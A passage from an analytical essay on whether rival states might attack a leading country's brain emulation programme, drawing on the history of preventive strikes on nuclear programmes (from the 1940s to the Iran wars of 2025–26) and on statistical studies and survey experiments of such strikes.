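Scanning could also be the last technology to be ready, a case that Hanson's passage does not separate from the others. The jump would be as large as with a late cell model, because cheap computers would already be available. But the rival could anticipate it. Animal emulations would already have shown that the cell models worked, and the leader would need about 16,000 microscopes for a year to do the scan, according to the LessWrong estimate. An intelligence service that counted the microscopes could estimate when the scan would be finished.

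This order seems to carry the highest risk of preventive attack. The rival would expect a sudden and very large loss of power, would know roughly when it was coming, and would have a building to target. When cell models come last, the rival doesn't know the date and may have no target, so the leader is more likely to surprise everyone. That would be bad for the rival and possibly for the world, even without an attack on the laboratory. This comparison is an inference from Hanson's argument and the cost estimates, and it would be weaker if the leader scanned in secret at many small sites.

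Computing seems unlikely to be the last of the three technologies to be ready, because it is already far ahead of scanning and cell models. If those two take several more decades, as people in the field expect, computing will have had time to become cheap enough for a sudden transition.

### Early arrival, stolen computers and open research

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude from the same reasoning that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner. Processors would be slower then, so its effects would be more gradual and other states would have longer to adjust. This advice is difficult to follow, though, because it requires speeding up scanning and cell modelling while computing keeps getting cheaper regardless. A crash programme in one country might also look to rivals like the bid for superiority they feared.

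They add, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Presumably one group would find it harder to control a large and varied first population. But a state that stored many scans while it waited for the last cell models could start running all of them at once, so a larger first population would help only if the emulations belonged to more than one government.

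Eckersley and Sandberg, who warn about stolen computing power, think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time in practice. They do not single out preventive attack, but theft could change the argument that the shortage of hardware gives everyone time if computers are the last of the necessary technologies to arrive. A leader with one per cent of the world's AI chips, enough for about 50 of the first emulations, could run 5,000 if it seized the rest, and it would be using its rivals' data centres against them.

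A rival could shorten the leader's advantage by stealing the emulation, while the leader could increase it, perhaps overnight, by taking over other people's computers. Poor security would probably allow both, and which mattered more would depend on who was better at breaking into computers.

Eckersley and Sandberg lean tentatively towards open science and free software in brain emulation research. They think openness would make the technology safer if states can secure the computers that run emulations, but might make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure.

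Cell models would alarm rivals as the last step toward brain emulation because they could be developed in secret. Open publication would remove much of that secrecy, but a state with more chips could still run more emulations with the same software. Openness would therefore probably reassure a government with large data centres of its own far more than one without them.

Emulation might also be a short stage. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, presents joint work with Shulman that describes emulation as "not a stable resting point" but something that may help people build safe AI. If the leader's emulations soon designed something more capable than themselves, a rival that had matched the leader's emulations could fall behind again. Sharing the first emulation would then reassure rivals only temporarily, unless the agreement to share it also covered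 what the emulations built next.

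## How states have dealt with rivals' nuclear programmes

Writers on emulation have thought in detail about what a leading state might do, but have said little about how a frightened rival might respond. Nuclear history is a partial analogy, because several governments have watched an enemy work towards an atomic bomb and had to decide whether to stop it by force.

### Washington and the Soviet bomb

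From August 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials knew the monopoly would end. In April 1950 NSC-68, a strategy paper by President Truman's advisers, warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise attack. The United States held an advantage that was about to run out, and the bargaining models predict war in that situation.

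Gentile, a military historian, finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread in these years, though its advocates often spoke cryptically because Americans disliked the idea of striking first. Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, discuss a book in which the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars had realised. Betts notes that Trachtenberg's own research changed his mind on the point. Jervis has doubts about Trachtenberg's method, because leaders often improvise and follow contradictory policies. But President Eisenhower himself raised the idea in September 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wondering whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favourable moment.

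One reason the United States held back was that a war might not have succeeded. According to Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, a committee working for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in May 1949 that the Soviet Union would remain undefeated even if atomic bombs hit seventy of its cities. NSC-68 estimated that even after such an attack, the Soviet army could overrun most of Europe and Asia. Attacking only the bomb programme was hardly an option, because American intelligence knew little about where the plants were. Three weeks after the first Soviet test, CIA analysts who had not yet heard of it still thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in 1953.

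The Truman administration chose to rearm. In *Making Grand Strategy*, Trachtenberg (1999) argues that NSC-68 called for forces so superior that the United States could push the Soviets back without a war. The build-up took two years to change the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. By the end of 1954 Eisenhower's government had settled for defending what the West already held.

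Trachtenberg also thinks the division of Europe was stable in principle, and that the serious risk of war came from one dispute, over how strong and independent West Germany would become. If he is right, a shift in power is most dangerous between states that already have something specific to fight about. An emulation programme would then be more likely to be attacked in a country with an active territorial dispute than in one without.

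In these years the United States was the kind of leader that Shulman and Tomasik worry about, one tempted to strike before its lead disappeared. It held back, which is mildly reassuring, but it did so partly because its bombs could not have won the war that followed a strike. A leader with mature emulations might be able to win such a war.

### Planning to strike China

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale bomb programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. By the time John F. Kennedy became president, the Soviet Union had stopped helping China, which continued alone. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s".

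*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) reconstructs from declassified papers how the Kennedy administration responded to China's nuclear programme. The papers record a good deal of planning for preventive action, although Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy later dismissed the discussions as talk. At the end of July 1963 the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack the Chinese nuclear plants with conventional bombs. The columnist Stewart Alsop wrote that autumn that the job was technically easy and would take a few small explosions. The Joint Chiefs' plan, finished in December, required so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack instead.

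Much of the effort went into finding a way to strike without taking the blame. Kennedy mused about sending "an anonymous airplane". The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry on a June 1963 White House meeting at which the idea of an "accidental drop" came up. Officials later removed that passage from the published record. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far inland as Baotou without being shot down, and said he didn't want another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba.

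Kennedy also tried to recruit the Soviet Union, by then on bad terms with China. In July 1963 he told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He said that China would become "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons, since those without them shouted loudest.

The planners knew little about their target. In the *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* of July 1963, published by the Office of the Historian, American intelligence analysts conceded that the gaps in their information were too large to judge the state of China's programme. They assumed that China would make its first bomb from plutonium and suspected that it had a reactor at Baotou. The plant there in fact made a uranium compound, and China was enriching uranium for the bomb at Lanzhou. A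 raid on the supposed reactor might have done some damage, but the attackers would have been wrong about what they had hit.

Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in a study that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia for the indefinite future. He reasoned that Chinese leaders would have to stay cautious because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach America. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his view that even intercontinental missiles would not remove "this basic asymmetry". In a 1964 paper, Johnson also wrote that bombing China's nuclear plants would at best close them for a few years.

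The Diplomat's title overstates the study's influence. Kennedy probably never saw it, and Bundy still favoured force after it had circulated. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. Johnson faced an election in the autumn of 1964 and wanted no confrontation, and Moscow still refused to join in. China tested its bomb on 16 October, and American officials were startled to find that it contained enriched uranium. After that they considered attacking only if China first committed major aggression against a neighbour.

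A rival deciding whether to attack an emulation programme could repeat this episode closely. It would be unsure which facility mattered, look for a deniable method, and want another great power on its side. Its estimate of what the technology would change might come late and have little influence. The estimate also might not be reassuring, as Robert Johnson's was, because his depended on the United States being far stronger than China and expecting to remain so.

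### Threats without strikes

Five years later the Soviet Union considered attacking China. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought on Zhenbao, an island in a border river. Moscow then offered to negotiate while hinting that it might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear plants. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such a strike. National Security Archive (2001) describes American officials speculating that the Soviet Union might actually attack.

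At first Beijing did not take the threats seriously. That changed dramatically over the summer, according to CNA's *Sino Soviet Border Conflict*, and on 27 August the CIA's director briefed the press on Moscow's soundings. Chinese leaders left Beijing. They also put their small nuclear force on full alert for the only time in its history, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). Border talks began in October, and the crisis passed.

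The threat led China to negotiate over the border but did not stop its nuclear programme. For some weeks, the frightened Chinese government had its weapons on alert and its leaders scattered, and a false alarm would have been unusually dangerous. A nuclear-armed state might well respond in the same way, by raising the readiness of its missiles, if a rival threatened its emulation programme.

North Korea shows that a target can deter an attack without nuclear weapons. In June 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon, whose location was well known, and Defense Secretary William Perry was confident that the raid would succeed. But North Korean artillery could shell Seoul, and the Pentagon expected hundreds of thousands of casualties if war followed. After former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, talks resumed and North Korea agreed to freeze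 the reactor, though it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### Osirak

Iraq bought a research reactor called Osirak from France in the 1970s and built it outside Baghdad. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. He wanted to act before engineers loaded the fuel, because bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material over the city. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor. Iraq had no good way to hit back and was already fighting Iran, whose jets had lightly damaged the site the year before. The UN Security Council condemned the raid with American support.

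Supporters of Israel's 1981 air raid argue that it ended Iraq's attempt to build a nuclear weapon. After the 1991 Gulf War, the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, thanked the general who had commanded Israel's air force at the time of the raid for making his own job easier.

The political scientist Dan Reiter disputes this account in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osirak* (2005). He argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to divert any. After the raid, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret.

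In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer draws on Iraqi sources to study the effects of Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. She finds that Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear weapons option without a firm decision, and that the bombing led it to start a covert weapons programme. The programme had to take a slower and more difficult technical route and was badly run, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

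Her evidence shows that the raid did not end Iraq's effort. It is harder to say whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, because nobody knows what Saddam Hussein would have done with a working reactor under French supervision. He had no bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990, and it took the war that followed and years of inspections to dismantle the programme. The 1981 raid may have gained Israel time but left it facing a more determined opponent whose work it could no longer see.

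The same could happen with emulation. A government might be funding brain scanning mainly for medicine, with only a loose interest in military uses. If a rival bombed the scanning centre, that government would have a strong reason to start again in secret and put the military in charge.

### Al-Kibar and Stuxnet

In 2007 Israel obtained photographs of a nearly finished reactor of North Korean design inside a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American analysts were sure it was a reactor but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they could find no plant for extracting plutonium. Bush declined, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September.

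Olmert's government then said nothing, and Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018. It kept silent so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could deny that there had been a reactor and avoid having to avenge it. Assad had the ruins bulldozed. Because both governments preferred to keep quiet, an open strike ended almost like an act of sabotage. Syria is not known to have tried again, but civil war broke out there less than four years later, so the raid cannot be the only reason.

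The United States and Israel used malware against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The malware, Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, took over the controllers that ran the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. It changed the centrifuges' speed until they broke, and it showed the operators normal readings in the meantime. Iran removed about a thousand centrifuges around the start of 2010. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted responsibility.

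Estimates of how long the attack delayed Iran's programme range from almost no time to about two years, and Iran was soon enriching more uranium than before. The attack led to neither war nor retaliation, but it did not stop the programme.

Falsifying readings might work even better against an emulation project. Centrifuges are well understood, so engineers who keep losing them will eventually suspect sabotage, but researchers building the first emulation would expect failures. If the emulated brain could not form memories, they might blame their cell models for months before suspecting that someone had altered the data.

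### Iran in 2025 and 2026

According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent by June 2025, a short technical step from weapons grade. That was enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. On 13 June Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles hit the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days.

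The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working. Early on, a leaked American military intelligence report estimated the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon estimated about two years. People quoted in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* said American intelligence agencies later estimated that Iran had been three to six months from a bomb before the attacks and was nine months to a year from one afterwards. By those estimates, the strikes added three to nine months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to.

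The first strikes also left inspectors unable to check any of the bombed sites, which Iran has kept closed to them since. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the IAEA could not provide any information on the size or whereabouts of the enriched uranium, which its guidelines require it to check every month. American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February without reaching a deal. Two days later, eight months after the first strikes, the United States and Israel attacked again.

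The second war was far larger. It began with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, and the American government's stated aims included changing the regime as well as preventing a bomb. Iran responded by attacking American allies in the Gulf and severely restricting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Several ceasefires failed. By August, the war was depleting American military stocks and political support, according to Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026). By November, it had cost the United States about $48 billion in military spending.

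After two months of the campaign, American intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb, partly because the strikes had mostly targeted conventional forces and partly because Iran still had uranium. In April the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in Israel National News' *IAEA chief* (2026) that most of it was probably still at Isfahan, which was less damaged than the other sites. Experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) said Iran still had enough for up to ten bombs.

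The Israeli commentator Ron Ben-Yishai (2026) gives the most favourable assessment in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*. He estimates a delay of three to five years, though he adds that the uranium remains. He and the American agencies may be measuring different things. Rebuilding an enrichment industry could take years, while making a single bomb from the existing uranium would need only a small hidden plant.

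Iran may have another enrichment plant at Isfahan. It told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Seventeen months later, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. By then, the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*).

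Two of the world's most capable air forces wrecked the factories but could not account for a few hundred kilograms of the uranium made there. This is the most instructive part of the story for emulation, because a finished brain scan would be far easier to hide than the uranium.

### Retaliation, location and delay

None of the states attacked in these cases could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iraq and Syria could barely respond. Iran could, but in 2025 it was weaker than it had been for years, after Israel had damaged its air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah. American leaders chose not to attack the Soviet Union, whose army threatened Europe, or North Korea, whose artillery threatened Seoul. They also did not attack China in 1963, although it could not strike the United States, so a target's weakness is not enough to bring on an attack.

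The states most likely to lead in emulation, the United States and China, both have nuclear missiles on submarines. An open attack on either's laboratories would be without precedent. The closest guide is the Soviet Union's decision not to strike China's nuclear sites in 1969. Stuxnet suggests that rivals might be more willing to use sabotage, though Iran had no nuclear weapons when it was targeted in 2010.

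Israel attacked Iraq and Syria when each had a single reactor and Israel knew exactly where it was. The Americans lacked that knowledge in the Soviet and Chinese cases, and in Iran they knew where the main plants were but not where the uranium was. An emulation programme would resemble Iraq's Osirak reactor only during scanning, when destroying one hall of microscopes might stop the whole programme.

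Israel's leaders have repeatedly been willing to attack a nuclear programme only to delay it, hoping that something would change in the meantime. In Iraq something did change, because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost. In Iran, the attackers felt they had to strike again eight months after the 2025 attack. In the earlier bargaining example, a war in which the rival lost 2 units was worthwhile only if it gained at least five periods of delay. The Iran strikes gained much less time per attack, and the second round cost many times more than the first.

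A rival with its own emulation programme might value a short delay more than Israel did. If it were six months behind, a six-month delay would let it catch up. A rival ten years behind would have to keep attacking, and the leading state would learn from each attack how to hide its programme better.

The great powers have also been unwilling to help one another stop a rival's nuclear programme. The United States sounded out the Soviet Union about acting against China's programme in 1963, and the Soviet Union sounded out the United States about attacking it in 1969. Neither got the support it wanted. A state that feared the leading state's emulations would probably fear other states too, and might hesitate to start a war that left a third power ahead.

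Threats of attack also have a mixed record. American pressure over Taiwan prompted Mao to start his programme, and according to Burr and Richelson, a second crisis in 1958 and the arrival of American nuclear weapons on the island strengthened his commitment to it. Iran, however, stopped organised work on weapon design in 2003, a few months after the United States invaded neighbouring Iraq. American intelligence agencies later attributed the halt to international pressure, and fear of being invaded next may have played a part. But Iran kept its enrichment programme, which Israel and the United States bombed in 2025.

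### Fear of a bomb and fear of dominance

A small nuclear arsenal mainly protects its owner from attack. American officials understood this about China even while some of them planned to bomb it. According to the National Security Archive, the State Department's study concluded in October 1963 that a bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory. A new nuclear state's neighbours lose some freedom to threaten it and may worry that it will grow bolder, but they do not usually expect it to disarm or rule them. This allowed the Johnson administration to tolerate the Chinese bomb, and Moscow to tolerate a nuclear-armed neighbour it had fought.

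Rivals would also fear emulation because the leader might use copied researchers to design missile defences and find submarines, taking away the deterrent that its rivals already had. Robert Johnson could reassure his colleagues because the asymmetry between the two countries favoured America. An official who wrote the same study for a rival of the leader might find that the asymmetry favoured the leader. States have seldom had to choose between attacking and being dominated, so their past restraint may understate how willing they would be to attack an emulation programme.

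During the Second World War, Britain and the United States feared that Germany would get the atomic bomb first and win with it. Norwegian commandos sent from Britain destroyed the heavy-water equipment at Vemork in occupied Norway in February 1943, American bombers hit the plant that November, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining stock in 1944. The Allies learned later that Germany had been far from building a bomb. They had acted on a forecast about a weapon nobody had built, as a rival of an emulation programme would. But they were already at war with Germany, so the raids did them little harm apart from the deaths of people who took part and of Norwegian civilians.

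The other precedent is the Soviet Union after Hiroshima. Stalin faced a hostile state that had a weapon he lacked and a lead of unknown length, which is roughly the position a rival would be in once the leading state's emulations worked. He could not reach the American plants and already had spies inside the programme, so instead of attacking he copied the bomb, and had one in four years. A rival that could steal a working emulation might need far less time.

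After August 1945, every government knew what an atomic bomb could do. No brain emulation has ever designed a weapon, so governments have no similar evidence of what emulation could do militarily. Even with the bomb's whole record available to them, American officials in 1963 misjudged what a Chinese bomb would change.

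## Statistical studies and survey experiments on preventive strikes

Osirak and Natanz are famous because they were attacked, but most nuclear programmes never were. Comparing programmes that were attacked with those that were not is one way to learn what leads to an attack. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps set out to make this comparison in 2007, after Israel's raid on Syria.

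### Which programmes other states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, searched the years from 1941 to 2000 for every case in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons in order to delay a bomb. They counted an attack as seriously considered if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised one that never happened, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private. Actual attacks are rare, so including these cases gave them more to study.

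They expected states that felt highly threatened to attack, and they tested three possible sources of the threat: past violent conflict with the other state, a highly autocratic government there, and diverging foreign policy interests. They found support for this account and very little for the alternatives.

Fuhrmann and Kreps reported a coefficient of 2.845 for violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006, and Fox and colleagues got the same numbers in 2020 using the original data and code. If past conflict made no difference, chance would produce an estimate that far from zero about five times in a thousand. The size of the effect is much less certain, since two standard errors either side of the estimate give a range from about 0.8 to 4.9. Repeating the calculation with the same data could not show whether Fuhrmann and Kreps had classified the historical cases correctly.

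Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, distinguish considering an attack from carrying one out. States are much more likely to consider attacking an autocracy's nuclear programme than a democracy's, but actual attacks have typically followed violence between the two countries. Fuhrmann and Kreps knew of only two peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, and both countries had belonged to the coalitions that fought Israel in 1967 and 1973. Neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran, so they thought an attack on it was less likely than the press was suggesting.

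Israel attacked Iran thirteen years later, in June 2025. This does not refute them, because they had never ruled out an attack, and Israel and Iran had already fired on each other's territory in April and October 2024. But anyone who relied on past violence as a warning sign would have had only fourteen months' notice.

If the pattern holds for emulation, India and Pakistan would be more likely to attack each other's programmes than the United States and China would, since the latter two have fought only one war, in Korea in the early 1950s. Fuhrmann and Kreps think past violence matters because a state fears that an old enemy will use the bomb to settle their quarrel, and it could fear the same of an enemy with emulations. However, a rival that expected the leader to dominate everyone would feel threatened even without an old quarrel, so the absence of one is less reassuring for emulation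 than for a small nuclear arsenal.

The finding about autocracies is harder to apply to brain emulation. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann points out that every attack on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although the democracies Australia, Britain, France and India all built or considered building a bomb. He suggests that other governments expect elected leaders to be less reckless because legislatures and courts restrain them. But his list of attacks that states considered and dropped includes Egypt's plan to destroy Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona in 1967 and Pakistan's interest in hitting Indian installations in 1984. Egypt and Pakistan were not democracies, and their rivals' elections evidently did not reassure them. Restraint by Congress would probably do little to reassure China's government if an American laboratory were close to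 a working emulation. An elected government with emulated officials and soldiers might also depend less on the people who now restrain it.

In an earlier version of the 2010 study, Fuhrmann and Kreps report that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deters states from attacking nuclear programmes. There are good reasons to think this finding does not apply to the likely leaders in emulation. The study left out targets that already had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann also writes that the United States did not bomb China or North Korea partly because of the military consequences, and that India left Pakistan's enrichment plant alone partly for fear of condemnation. The threat of retaliation may have prevented some attacks even if a statistical test could not detect the effect in so few cases.

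Fuhrmann mentions only one attack on a nuclear-armed state's nuclear site. In 1991, Iraq, which was already at war, fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona site, and they landed nowhere near it.

### A small and selective record

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941, all on the nuclear programmes of four countries: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Many were repeat raids on the same plant. Some also had other purposes, such as Iraq's raids on Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr, which were part of a wider campaign against economic targets. Without the attacks by and on Saddam Hussein's Iraq, Fuhrmann's list would contain little except the Allied operations in Norway and Israel's raid on Syria, so any general rule drawn from it partly describes the behaviour of one government and its enemies.

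The nuclear programmes that nobody attacked are also hard to interpret. The United States did not want to stop its ally Britain from getting the bomb. Zambia may have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s, but Fuhrmann notes that Zambia would have struggled to destroy South Africa's nuclear plants on its own. Other states wanted to attack and were able to, but decided that the consequences would be too severe. All three cases look the same in a list of attacks, but only the last is evidence that deterrence works.

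Counting the plans that leaders dropped helps to separate these situations, but the count depends on which archives are open. Historians can read many of the Kennedy administration's papers about bombing China. Few comparable Soviet or Chinese papers are public, so the data probably understate how often those governments considered a strike. Such a database would also miss most of a rival's plans against an emulation programme while the programme was under way.

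The data omit states that never started a nuclear programme because they feared an attack. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of preventive war keeps the peace by deterring such states when others can see the decision to build. Testing whether threats make the world more stable would require counting these states, but they may be hard to identify because they have no programme to find. If there were many of them, the threat would look stabilising and the attacks in the data would be exceptions. The statistics are therefore better evidence of whether rivals would attack than of whether the threat of attack keeps the peace.

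Much covert action also falls outside the strike data. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* describes a separate dataset of scientists whom foreign states captured, threatened, injured or killed. At least four countries have targeted scientists in nine national programmes, more than twice the number of programmes on Fuhrmann's list of attacks. Emulation research would be vulnerable to the same methods while it depended on a few experts. Once a state could run emulations of those experts, it would keep their knowledge even if they were killed.

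Doreen Horschig's newer dataset, compiled for *Turning a Blind Eye*, covers preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023 and shows an overall upward trend. She notes that few countries have openly admitted to such attacks. Adding the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 would make the recent part of the trend steeper. But there are so few attacks that a single crisis can change the slope, and some of the rise may come from better reporting of covert operations.

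### When an attack delays a programme

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann examine the consequences of attacks. They report that some past attacks hindered the target's ability to build nuclear weapons, and that those attacks took place under favourable conditions. Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria each had a single main target, whereas American bombing in the 1991 Gulf War achieved less because nobody outside Iraq knew where all the plants were, or even that some existed.

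Fuhrmann and Kreps also found an indirect benefit for attackers. A raid can make a programme so notorious that foreign suppliers stay away, as France did when it refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after Osirak. They doubted that an attacker could repeat these successes against Iran, because it had scattered its facilities, might have hidden others, relied less on foreign help and had enough skilled people to rebuild. The short delay after the 2025 strikes suggests they were right.

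Kreps and Fuhrmann's conditions carry over to emulation better than most of the statistical results, because they concern physical damage rather than a government's fears. A state that imported its microscopes or AI chips could lose its suppliers after a raid, so it would be hurt more than a state that made its own. The American and Chinese programmes would probably resemble Iran's more than Iraq's, because they would have many skilled people and a large domestic industry. But Kreps and Fuhrmann studied facilities that make nuclear material, which can't be restored from a backup as an emulation project's data could be.

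### Strong states and weak targets

In *Unfair fights*, Schub (2017) argues that preventive conflict is more likely when a rising state and the strongest state start out unequal than when the rising state has nearly caught up. In a poster on an earlier version of the work, he explains that when the initial imbalance is large, a smaller shift in power is enough to make bargaining fail. He also reports statistical tests that relax assumptions from earlier studies and support the claim.

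One of his reasons is that the damage a war does depends on who is fighting. In Powell's version of the bargaining model, a war that destroys a fifth of what the states are fighting over makes sense only if the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If a war against a much weaker state would destroy only a twentieth, the threshold is about 5 points. The stronger state would then have reason to attack over a shift in power that two equals could settle by negotiation.

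Schub's other reason is the certainty effect, psychologists' term for the extra weight people give to outcomes they regard as sure. A government almost certain to win a war now may mind losing that certainty more than it would mind an equal drop in already doubtful chances.

This gives some support to Hanson's suggestion that a big new technology frightens the states that are ahead, and it is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's judgement that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than a war to prevent one. A superpower might be more willing to attack a small country's emulation programme than another superpower's. War between the United States and China would be far more destructive, so emulation would have to shift power much further before an attack made sense. It might do so if emulations ran a thousand times faster than human brains, as Hanson suggests, and Schub's result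 would then offer little reassurance.

### Public support for a strike

Historical data cannot show what would have happened if Iraq had been a democracy. Survey experiments avoid this problem by describing a hypothetical country and varying one fact about it. *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks, 2013) reports such an experiment, conducted through opinion polls in the United States and Britain. Respondents read about a country on the brink of developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not, and they then said whether they would support a military strike on it. Because respondents were randomly assigned to the two versions, a difference in support between the groups can be attributed to the country's form of government.

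Respondents were substantially less willing to strike a democracy than an otherwise identical autocracy. Tomz and Weeks conclude that this was mainly because respondents saw a democracy as less threatening and attacking it as more immoral. On the whole, respondents did not expect a strike on a democracy to do their own country more harm or to be more likely to fail.

In *Separate but Unequal*, Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025) argued instead that Americans who read "democracy" picture a mostly white country, and that racial bias accounts for much of the reluctance. In their experiment, some respondents learned only the country's form of government, while others also learned whether its population was mostly white.

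Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the results. Calling the country a democracy lowered support by 0.31 points on the survey's scale when respondents were told nothing about race, and by 0.25 when they were told. The difference of 0.06 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.74). Whether the population was white had no statistically clear effect of its own (p = 0.15). Tomz and Weeks were defending their own earlier finding, but they used a test their critics had committed to before the experiment. On this evidence, the country's form of government seems to affect support independently of race.

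The result also holds outside the United States and Britain. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024) ran preregistered repeats of this experiment and three others in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, and found that all four results generalised well. All seven countries are democracies, however. In another experiment, in Brazil and China, UN approval affected support for force more than the target's form of government did. After accounting for UN approval, the researchers found that Chinese respondents did not appear to distinguish between democracies and other countries.

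If an autocracy led in emulation, voters in a rival democracy might therefore be easier to persuade that a strike was justified. A democracy in the lead could expect some reluctance to strike from voters in other democracies, but perhaps none from the Chinese public. Survey respondents already know what a nuclear weapon does, but most would have to be told what an emulation is. If the description stressed copies of weapons scientists, they might feel as threatened as they do by a bomb. If it stressed medical brain research, or people living as emulations inside the computers, they might consider a strike much more immoral. The effect that Tomz and Weeks measured for nuclear programmes might therefore be larger or smaller for emulation.

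Public attitudes are also only one influence on a government's decision. A president would have intelligence that voters lack and would have to consider the enemy's next move. Survey respondents judge a strike before anyone has suffered from it, whereas support for a real attack would depend on how the war went. Voters in a democracy can punish a leader for an open war, as the fall in American political support for the Iran war suggests. They have less influence over covert action like Stuxnet, because governments plan it in secret and may never admit to it. A rival that used malware instead of missiles could act before its own public had heard of the emulation programme.

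## What an attack on an emulation programme could destroy

States that bombed nuclear plants hoped to gain time, and how much they gained depended on what the target could replace. An emulation programme would need a preserved brain, microscopes to scan it, software that turns the images into a wiring diagram, models of how brain cells behave, and data centres to run the result. The leading state might need years to replace some of these but could restore others from a backup within days.

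An attack now would achieve almost nothing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Researchers have complete wiring maps of the fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In mice, the largest detailed map covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, and current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. The fly maps are online, so scientists elsewhere would still have copies even if an attack destroyed every laboratory that made them.

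### The brain and the microscopes

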